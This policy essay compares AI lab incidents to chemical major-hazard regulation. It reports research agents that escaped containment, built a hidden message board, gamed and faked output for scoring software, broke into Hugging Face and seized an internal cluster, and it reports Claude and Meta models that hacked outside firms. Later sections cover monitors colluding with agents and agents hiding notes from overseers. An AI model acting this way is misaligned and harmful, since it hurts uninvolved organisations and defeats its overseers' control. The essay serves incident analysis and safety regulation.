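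National authorities notify the European Commission of the most serious cases, including any that cause a death or at least €500,000 of damage outside the site. They also report any accidental release of at least 5 per cent of a substance's upper-tier quantity (1.25 tonnes for chlorine), even if it hurts nobody.

A loss of containment is the escape of a hazard from the equipment or environment meant to hold it. Seveso III does not define the phrase, which can mean anything from a dripping valve to a burst tank.

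A near miss is an event that could have become a major accident but did not. Seveso operators must have procedures for reporting and investigating near misses, especially those in which a protective measure failed. OSHA's process safety standard gives employers 48 hours to start investigating any incident that caused, or "could reasonably have resulted in," a catastrophic release. The investigators, who must include someone with knowledge of the process, write a report on what happened, the contributing factors and their recommendations. The employer has to resolve the findings, go over the report with the staff whose work it affects and keep it for five years. The employer doesn't have to send the report to OSHA, so inspectors see it only if they ask for it.

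### Ten weeks at OpenAI

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many training environments, agents had no permitted way to reach the internet or communicate with one another. Some found ways to do both, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent left the first note for others on a shared internal software service, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' messages. On 8 July agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.

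By then OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The company wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test with fewer safeguards than its commercial products have. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

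Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Within hours, some had worked out how to produce the correct strings without doing the tasks. Their written reasoning showed they expected the scoring software to reject these answers, so hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mostly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never ran the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

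The agents found Hugging Face passwords or access keys that users had left exposed on the internet. By 12 July they had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and by 19 July had taken full control of a research cluster.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on the platform. OpenAI says that its monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July and that its staff connected this with Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges instead that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss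 of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, the attack was over before OpenAI knew of it.

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. The later finding that they had done so mostly to understand the scorer shows why the Seveso Directive requires operators to update their first account of an accident.

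The independent investigation has limits too. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators also relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their scope. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but provides little evidence of how the company managed them, which is where a chemical accident investigator would have spent most of the time.

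### An open connection at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open.

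In one of the three cases, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. The earliest break-ins happened in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing.

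Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The details mostly support this, since the models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords and did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet. However, the oldest of the three models kept attacking one company after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real.

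Meta's case followed on 6 August. Irregular had made the same mistake, and a Meta model broke into an outside company's systems. An Irregular spokesperson said the incident involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Two weeks earlier, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had warned that silence from companies such as Meta didn't mean they had no incidents to disclose.

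### What the AI laws required

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in the same words. SB 53, in force since January, gives developers 15 days from discovery to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Hugging Face break-in arguably fell outside the definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

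Three of the four kinds of incident on the list require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in July. The fourth kind covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

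Evidence that has emerged since Arnold and Llerena wrote in July strengthens the case for deception but does not settle it. The agents studied how to alter their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked output. But Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that all the faked output the investigators saw came from obvious trial runs and that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Mostly they were trying to deceive scoring software, and a court would have to decide whether such software counts as a developer's control.

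SB 53's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. ExploitGym tests hacking, so KQED reads too much into the exclusion when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to meet. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but a lawyer could argue that the models' abilities had raised the risk and the break-in only revealed it.

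Arnold and Llerena's best point is that the definition depends on things a developer often can't know until someone has investigated, such as whether a model was deceptive or what an incident implies about catastrophes. A report is meant to start that investigation. Even when developers must report, they have to provide little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on whether an event was unexpected, revealed an advanced ability in a dangerous field or exposed a security failure.

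In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But these duties apply to models on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, its commercial model, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, according to Greenblatt, so OpenAI could argue that it had to report only a small part of the attack. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the company didn't mention the AI Office in its July announcement. It is unclear whether the office received a report.

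### California goes to court

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance (harm to a whole community). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. A company spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

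The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has tested the claim, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as losing control. If the figures are roughly right, OpenAI left about two-thirds of the incidents out of its voluntary disclosures.

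The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court treated the 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But the court could count violations differently. The state also wants any profits from the alleged practices and an order to change those practices.

A separate coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI never released it, and officials who think of AI models as products may find it hard to describe an accident that happened before any sale.

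### What a near-miss rule would have done

No AI law contains a near-miss rule like OSHA's, so one has to be adapted from the chemical rule. An AI version might cover every event in which an agent crossed a boundary meant to contain it and could reasonably have gone on to cause serious harm outside. That rule would apply to OpenAI's timeline as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Event | State AI laws | Rule modelled on OSHA's |
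|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First note left on a shared service | Probably no duty | Entry in a log |
| 26 May | Agent reaches the internet | Probably no duty | Investigation begins by 28 May |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service | Probably no duty | Investigation begins by 28 June |
| 4 July | Agents crash the service | Probably no duty | Investigation begins by 6 July |
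| 10–12 July | Attack on Hugging Face | Arguable | Investigation, with a report to the authority if the law followed Seveso |

The investigation due by 28 May would have mattered most. OpenAI says an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed or understand what it meant. If the company had been required to write a report in May and review it with everyone whose work it affected, those leaders would probably have known. More than six weeks passed between the first internet access and the attack.

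It is less certain that an investigation would have prevented the attack. OpenAI responded to the July outage by addressing the weaknesses in the affected service, but the agents were back online almost as soon as it had been rebuilt. A good near-miss report would also have explained why the agents kept looking for a way out. Part of the reason was that the company had given very persistent models tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks from the test or trained the models to give up on them, much as a chemical engineer might replace a dangerous solvent before building a stronger tank.

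A rule this broad could create too much paperwork for companies, because agents try forbidden shortcuts all the time. The chemical industry has the same problem with leaks. The American Petroleum Institute's safety indicators sort events into four tiers: serious losses of containment, smaller losses, demands on safety equipment, and lapses in routine discipline. An AI version could put harm to outsiders in the first tier, unauthorised internet access without harm in the second, and attempts that the barriers stopped in the third. Companies would only need to count third-tier events and watch the trend. The Decoder reports that METR wants something similar, with companies logging all such incidents and independent researchers investigating the worst, or at least reviewing the investigation.

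California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's own count of incidents against it, so a company that keeps a thorough log creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Wijk and colleagues mention that they took a related worry into account when drafting their report, since harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. To encourage openness, American aviation lets pilots report mistakes confidentially, with some protection from penalties. An AI law could protect honest near-miss reports but penalise a developer that failed to investigate or repeated a mistake it had already recorded.

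### Was Hugging Face downwind?

*Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026), by the chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares the July incidents to industrial accidents. It argues that society regulates chemical plants because their accidents harm people who never signed a contract with them. When a large cloud service fails, its customers have at least chosen it. The faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024 directly affected only machines whose owners had installed the product. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not agreed to bear any risk from OpenAI's tests.

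This is a strong argument for regulating the test as well as the product. Product-safety law mainly protects buyers, users and people near them, and Hugging Face was none of these. A lawsuit can compensate a victim afterwards, but a neighbour without a contract can't negotiate for better safeguards beforehand, so someone else has to do it for them.

Mogull goes too far in two places. He thinks these may be the first significant cases of a cyber accident directly hitting an organisation with no relationship to its cause, but the Morris worm was an earlier one. A graduate student released it as an experiment in 1988, and it spread much faster than he intended, disabling thousands of computers whose owners had nothing to do with him. Mogull also compares any organisation that runs agents to the operator of a small chemical plant. His security advice to such organisations is sensible, but major-hazard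 law sets qualifying quantities in order to leave small sites out.

The word "downwind" also suggests that Hugging Face was hit by chance, when the agents went there because they inferred that it might hold something useful for the test. The word better fits the security company in Anthropic's case, because Claude didn't know that it existed. A law written only for bystanders would miss the more worrying pattern, in which an agent picks its victim.

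### The case for ordinary negligence

Other writers think the industrial comparison makes the AI companies look better than they should. Klonick (2026), a law professor writing a week after OpenAI's announcement, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that the company presented its own control failure as proof of its models' brilliance. In her view, OpenAI disabled its safeguards, misconfigured its containment and exposed an outsider to harm. She quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." California's complaint similarly calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

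The evidence published since then supports half of this. OpenAI missed warnings for weeks and resumed testing without understanding them, which is a management failure. But the claim that someone simply left access open fits Anthropic and Meta much better than OpenAI, whose agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws in software that other companies also use. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents, working together, reached milestones that they could not have reached alone.

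Major-hazard law requires precautions both because chemicals are dangerous and because companies are careless, so it doesn't have to choose between the two explanations. Klonick favours mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal testing and liability for harm to outsiders, which together are already close to site regulation. She objects mainly to the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced the day after OpenAI's announcement. It would make large developers report incidents and build the technical means to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The July case supports her doubts about relying on a switch, since OpenAI could not have used one before it knew there was something to stop.

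### Protecting the neighbours

Seveso has three sets of rules for the area around a site, and all of them assume that danger spreads through space.

Land-use planning rules require authorities to keep appropriate safety distances between hazardous establishments and places such as housing and busy public areas. Distance helps because a toxic cloud thins as it travels. An attack over a network does not weaken with distance, so physical separation gives no protection. The nearest equivalent is to restrict where on a network a dangerous activity can take place. For example, an authority could allow developers to test the hacking ability of models with reduced safeguards only on machines that share no services with anything connected to the internet.

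Separation is harder to judge than distance because agents, unlike chlorine, look for gaps. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out. If 1,200 agents act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 per cent. One or two will probably get out if the agents can't communicate, but all 1,200 might if they share a message board. A chemical engineer can usually treat a thousand identical valves as separate risks, but a developer can't do that with agents that pass on what they learn. In its safety calculations, the developer should assume that whatever one agent finds, the others will soon know.

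Pursuing a goal can also make an agent safer than a chemical. The newest Anthropic model in the three cases worked out that its target was real and stopped. This was a single run, and the model had already broken in, but a leaking gas cannot stop itself. Training therefore gives developers a kind of protection that chemical operators lack, though nobody should rely on it as the only barrier.

Emergency planning transfers better to AI. An upper-tier Seveso operator writes an internal emergency plan and gives the authorities the information they need to write an external one, and both plans must be tested at least every three years. An external plan for AI would mostly list people at other organisations who can act quickly, such as staff at software registries, cloud companies and model-sharing platforms, with agreed procedures for cancelling stolen credentials and preserving logs. In July,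 Hugging Face spent days defending itself without knowing the source of the attack. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and had still not reached one of them by 30 July. An emergency contact list might have saved days in both cases.

Developers could also give such platforms the network addresses they use for testing, much as Seveso operators must tell nearby residents what to do in an accident. A platform could then block those addresses or trace an attack in minutes. This would not always work, because OpenAI's agents relayed some of their traffic through an account on another public service, which would have hidden its source.

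In an emergency, a developer can stop agents running on its own machines, whereas a chemical plant can't stop a toxic cloud that is already over a town. But the developer can't stop copies that have left its machines. Removing the booby-trapped package from the registry didn't undo its effects on the 15 systems that had already run it, and stolen model weights would be much worse. An emergency plan should therefore treat these as different accidents, with fast shutdown when an agent's commands escape and warnings to likely targets when a model's weights do.

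The domino rules may be the most useful of the three. Authorities must identify groups of neighbouring sites where an accident could spread from one to another, and the operators in each group must share information about such accidents. For AI, services like Hugging Face would be obvious first candidates for such a group. Many companies build on the models Hugging Face hosts, so if the agents had altered those models, the damage could have spread to people with no connection to ExploitGym.

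Irregular's mistake was a different problem, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Anthropic and Meta both relied on Irregular, and the same fault affected both, rather than the incident at Anthropic triggering the one at Meta. Under an information-sharing duty that covered suppliers, Irregular would have had to warn every customer as soon as it learned of the fault, and Meta could have checked its own tests immediately. Testing companies hold no dangerous models of their own, so a law that applied only to holders of models would not cover them.

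## The safety report and the duty to demonstrate safety

Major-hazard law requires the operator of an upper-tier site to set out in writing, before anything goes wrong, what accidents could happen there and why its precautions are enough. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI in spring 2026, the company would have had to explain, before its agents started work, why they would not be able to reach the internet.

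### Who has to prove what

Article 5 of Seveso III requires the operator to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. Under Article 5(2), the operator must also prove to the competent authority, at any time, that it has done so. An inspector who doubts a safeguard therefore doesn't have to show that it would fail.

This burden matters most when evidence is scarce, because the side that bears it loses if neither side can prove its case. Suppose neither side knows whether a monitoring tool would catch a more capable agent. If the regulator had the burden, the work would continue. Under a rule like Article 5, the developer would have to test the tool before putting the new model into use.

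All Seveso operators carry this burden, but only upper-tier ones must write a safety report. Article 10 gives the report five purposes. The operator must demonstrate that it has a policy for preventing major accidents and a management system to carry it out; that it has identified the hazards and possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures; that the design, construction, operation and maintenance of its equipment are safe and reliable enough; and that it has an internal emergency plan. It must also give the authority enough information to decide what others may build nearby.

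The operator of a new site sends the authority the report a reasonable time before construction or operation starts, and names the organisations that helped to write it. The authority then tells the operator its conclusions. The operator must review the report at least every five years, after a major accident, and whenever new facts, including lessons from near misses, justify it. Under Article 11 it must also update the report before any modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. For an AI developer, each new generation of model would count as such a modification.

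### What goes into the report

Annex II lists the minimum contents of a safety report in five parts. Nobody appears to have drafted an equivalent list for AI developers, so the last column of this table is an adaptation.

| Part of the report | At a chemical site | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Policy, responsibilities, training | Who may stop a training run or an agent, and whom they answer to |
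| Surroundings | Location, weather, geology, neighbouring sites | Cloud companies, suppliers and outside services that the models could reach |
| Installation | Processes, inventory, how substances behave normally and in an accident | Models, their permissions, and test results with and without refusals |
| Accident scenarios | Causes, affected areas, lessons from past accidents | Ways for agents to escape or thieves to take weights, likely victims, lessons from July 2026 |
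| Limiting the damage | Gas detectors, shut-off valves, catch tanks, emergency teams | Monitoring, cancelled credentials, shutdown procedures, outside contacts |

Two details of Annex II would be useful in an AI law. The operator must describe either the probability of each accident scenario or the conditions under which it occurs, so a numerical probability isn't required. The operator must also review past accidents "with the same substances and processes", not only its own, and state what it has done to prevent them. Under a similar rule, every developer that tests models for hacking ability would have to explain what it had done to prevent mistakes like those at OpenAI and Irregular.

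Annex III covers the management system, including staff roles and training, hazard identification, operating procedures, management of change, emergency planning, performance monitoring and audit. One of the main failures at OpenAI was in this area. A warning that one team noticed didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage, and a report that described only the network's defences would have missed that.

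### Records kept on site

American workplace law requires much of the same analysis, but employers don't have to submit it to anyone or get official approval of it before starting the plant. Under the standard in the Code of Federal Regulations, the process hazard analysis must cover earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, the controls and what happens if they fail, the siting of the plant, and human factors. The employer may use a checklist, a fault tree, a hazard and operability study or another suitable method. It must act on the analysis team's recommendations, record how it resolved them, and keep the analysis for the life of the process.

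The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, has criticised this arrangement. After a pipe ruptured and caught fire at a Chevron refinery in California in 2012, CSB staff proposed in a draft that the state adopt a safety case regime. CSB's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* says that the federal standard does not require refineries to reduce their risks to a set level, and that companies need not submit their safety programmes for review. But Thompson's *Despite CSB Vote, Parts of ‘Safety Case’ Will be in State Refinery Reforms* reports that the board's members sent the draft back and questioned whether California needed such a regime. State officials still planned to use parts of the regime.

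An analysis kept on site is cheaper, and the employer can be franker in it, but nobody else judges the employer's reasoning until an inspector asks for the file. For AI developers, it seems sensible to keep the analysis of everyday changes on site and require a submitted report only from the few companies that hold the most dangerous models.

### How much safety is enough

In Britain, taking "all necessary measures" means reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), rather than taking every measure anyone could think of. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for an earlier version of the regulations and since withdrawn, treats the two phrases as equivalent. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* still includes ALARP.

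The test of what is "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board. The owner of a mine or factory may refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

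The withdrawn guidance reduces the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" For the second question, it values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, and mentions a suggestion that operators at the highest tolerable risks should spend up to ten times the benefit. Suppose a new valve would last 20 years and remove a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 50 people. It would prevent one death on average (0.001 × 50 × 20). An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to £1.65 million on the valve, and a factor of ten would raise the limit to £16.5 million.

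If the true chance were one in 100,000, the limit would fall to £165,000. A hundredfold error in estimating AI risk is quite possible. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such estimates highly unreliable and recommend that companies use them as one consideration among several, never as a strict rule. They also warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

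Showing that a risk is ALARP doesn't always require numbers. HSE settles most cases by comparing the operator's precautions with good practice, which it agrees with employers, unions and specialists. For a new technology without established good practice, the operator follows whatever practice is relevant, asks what more it could do, and must do it unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. That would work for many precautions at an AI company. For example, closing a known route out of a test environment costs little and is plainly worthwhile.

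HSE also tells its inspectors that a high standard doesn't become compulsory merely because a few employers have adopted it. This protects ordinary firms from having to match whichever firm does the most. But frontier AI has perhaps five to ten leading companies, and a few employers could be half of them, so an AI regulator might reasonably give their example more weight.

The test is harder to apply to extreme catastrophes. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that if an AI model had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity would seem to be infinite. They offer ALARP as a way round the problem, but it doesn't seem to work, because no sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss. Lawmakers would first have to decide what chance of such a loss is tolerable. According to Koessler and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator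 does this for individual deaths. It treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

### How a hazard and operability study works

An operator has to find out what might go wrong before it can weigh its precautions. One way to do this is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British chemical industry developed in the 1960s. A trained leader guides a small team of designers, operators and safety specialists through a detailed drawing of the plant. They divide the drawing into sections, such as one pipe or one reactor, and write down what each should do.

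The team then applies each of a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than", to conditions such as flow, temperature and pressure. "No flow" might mean a blocked pipe, and "reverse flow" a failed pump. For each believable deviation, the team records the possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. If the safeguards look inadequate, it recommends an action and makes someone responsible for it. The team repeats this for every section, which can take weeks for a large plant.

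At the Seveso factory, a team reviewing the reactor would have combined the guide word "no" with "stirring". One cause could be operators leaving a batch unfinished over a weekend. Heat would then build up in the top of the mixture until the reaction ran away. The existing safeguard was a relief valve, which protected the vessel by releasing its contents into the air. The team might then have recommended cooling each batch before the shift went home, or fitting a tank to catch whatever came out of the valve. But the guide words only prompt questions, so the team would have needed someone who knew that the mixture could go on heating itself.

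An AI developer could use HAZOP on the systems around its agents. For "more network access", the team would look for connections left open, and for "no monitoring", it would ask what happens if the logs stop. The method would work less well on the agents themselves, because it starts from a statement of what each part should do, and nobody can write a complete one for a general-purpose agent. Harm can also occur when every part is doing its job, such as when a monitor reliably checks for the wrong thing.

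### System-theoretic process analysis of a research agent

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks for this second kind of problem. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, whether or not any part has broken. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to an AI company after noticing that developers' published safety frameworks described no structured way of finding hazards.

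Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI agent that helps with research inside an imaginary developer. The agent can edit files and browse the web, and might be trying to smuggle out valuable code. A weaker AI model and a second copy of the agent check its work, and staff inspect whatever looks suspicious.

STPA has four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid and the dangerous situations that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller. Third, they take each control action, such as shutting the agent down, and ask how it could be unsafe to omit it, do it wrongly, do it at the wrong moment or continue it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out why these failures might happen.

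Mylius traced four unsafe actions to possible causes. Security staff might detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because research managers wanted to finish an important project. The command that clears the agent's memory between tasks might fail unnoticed because nothing checks that the memory is empty. The agent might persuade a human inspector that suspicious code was harmless, particularly if it dealt with the same person repeatedly. Or it might hide notes to itself in files it was allowed to edit, and so carry a plan from one task to the next.

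The last scenario closely resembles the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another about a year later. One match doesn't prove much, since an analyst who lists enough possibilities will get some right. But the method did lead to an ordinary file store, which a search for broken parts would have had no reason to examine, and that counts in its favour.

One person did the study at a desk, for a hypothetical company, and explored only one of six losses and one of 18 hazards. Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was a fairly easy test of STPA. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found the gaps, and recommends that a developer try the method on a real system.

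The analysis need not cost much. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that had contributed to at least four major incidents. Google would probably have avoided those incidents by doing the analysis earlier. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. It would be hard to call such a trivial expense grossly disproportionate for a company with thousands of engineers.

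### Safety reports and safety cases

A hazard analysis lists dangers and precautions, and a safety case adds the argument that the precautions are enough. A Seveso safety report covers a whole establishment and has compulsory contents, some of them purely descriptive, while a safety case usually covers one system in one setting and leaves its author free to choose the argument. A developer could file one report for everything it runs, containing a separate safety case for each of its most dangerous activities.

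Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they spread to other sectors after regulators began to doubt that following design rules was enough. The idea reached frontier AI mainly through a group of papers in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the developer has met them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The reader of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, which matches the burden in Article 5.

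Their sketch of a case for a current model argues mostly that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The case stops applying once improvements to the model use up a safety margin, and the developer must then write a new one. This is a good idea for a safety report on automated AI research, where the models change often.

Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering tradition that developed safety cases, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out most of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues think too many AI safety cases start when the model is finished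 and amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none.

This criticism matters especially for site regulation, because a case written just before release would not cover the months when the model was already working inside the company. Feakins and colleagues propose that developers record hazards from the start of development, show what they did about each one, and name whoever accepts the remaining risk. Their example is also only a sketch, built from published research rather than a developer's records, so it shows the form of a better case but not that anyone can complete one.

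Real safety reports for frontier AI are harder to find than templates for them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6 comes close, since it argues for a conclusion about a real model, but a reviewer with the power to send it back would probably have asked for more evidence than a staff survey.

### An entry for an escaped research agent

The following entry adapts Annex II to a hypothetical developer and describes its barriers only in general terms. Several hundred AI agents test changes to the company's training methods. They work on a closed network with a copy of the code and a fixed allowance of computing power, and are not permitted to use the internet or contact each other. In the accident scenario, agents escape the network and then damage another organisation's systems or steal the company's code.

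The entry lists three causes. An agent that cannot finish its task with the means it has may look for others. A service that the closed network shares with the rest of the company may be flawed or misconfigured. Staff may miss the early signs, or see them but lack the authority to act. Each cause has a precedent in the July disclosures or in Mylius's analysis, and the developer would have to cite these precedents under the rule on past accidents.

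| Barrier | Evidence the developer could offer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents can finish or abandon | Records of how often agents give up when a task is impossible | Whether the next model will do the same on longer tasks |
| Closed network | Attempts to get out by outside testers and by the strongest model that will run there | Flaws that only a stronger model would find |
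| Automated monitoring | Share of planted violations that it catches | Whether a real agent would behave like the planted ones |
| Human review of flagged actions | Reviewers' results on planted cases, with a second reviewer | Tiredness, and persuasion by the agent |
| Shutdown by staff on duty | Timed drills, including some without a manager's approval | Whether staff would act on ambiguous signs during an important project |

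Suppose the testers try 300 times to leave the closed network and fail every time. By the usual statistical rule, *n* attempts without an escape show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the escape rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 1 per cent. If 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used OpenAI's message board, each made one attempt, the test could not rule out 12 escapes.

The developer could therefore honestly state in the entry that the kinds of escape attempt it tested would probably fail, but not that an escape is very unlikely. It could also state that staff stopped the agents within a given number of minutes in the last drill, and that the entry covers only the named models, permissions and number of agents. The authority would then know which claim to check first and when the entry had gone out of date.

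### Scenarios, barriers and failure rates

A safety report is convincing if the operator knows the main ways an accident can happen, has barriers that don't all fail together, and has some evidence of how often each barrier fails. Chemical plants meet these conditions imperfectly, and AI developers meet some of them much better than others.

Developers can already name the main accidents, including an escaped agent, stolen weights, sabotage of a successor's training and help for a weapon-maker. But they can't list the routes to them. Chlorine leaves a tank through a limited number of valves, joints and holes, while OpenAI's agents found flaws that nobody had known about. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that public scenarios for AI tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks, and rarely follow the whole chain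 from hazard to harm. This condition therefore holds well enough for choosing barriers against escape and theft, but poorly for estimating what would happen afterwards.

Making safeguards independent is a bigger problem. If one gauge controls the filling of a petrol tank and also triggers the alarm, both fail when the gauge sticks. *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance from Scotland's environment regulator, SEPA, compares an overfill system with this shared weakness to one built from independent loops. Even separate devices can fail together if they are poorly maintained. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank's gauge stuck, its separate high-level switch also failed, and the escaping petrol exploded.

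Whether barriers fail independently greatly affects the risk. Suppose an AI agent must get past three barriers, each of which fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if one in ten failures of the first barrier comes from a cause that also disables the others, all three will fail together about one time in 1,000, a thousand times as often.

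AI safety barriers share many causes of failure. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots, and Mylius's scenario even allows for the two to cooperate. Five monitors from one family of models might therefore protect little better than one. A single administrator's account may control the network, the logs and the shutdown command. Touzet and colleagues add that attackers learn, so a hundred failed attempts make the next more likely to succeed. Developers can get some independence by combining different kinds of barriers, such as a network with no physical connection to the outside, human reviewers who see the agent's raw actions rather than its account of them, and a shutdown that the cloud company can carry out.

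Evidence about failure rates is the weakest of the three. Engineers have decades of records for valves and pumps, but Touzet and colleagues stress that there is almost no historical data for AI. One of the few published counts is from Anthropic's review of its hacking tests, in which about one run in 23,500 broke into a real system. Those break-ins depended on the open connection, so the figure doesn't apply to a properly closed network or to a different model.

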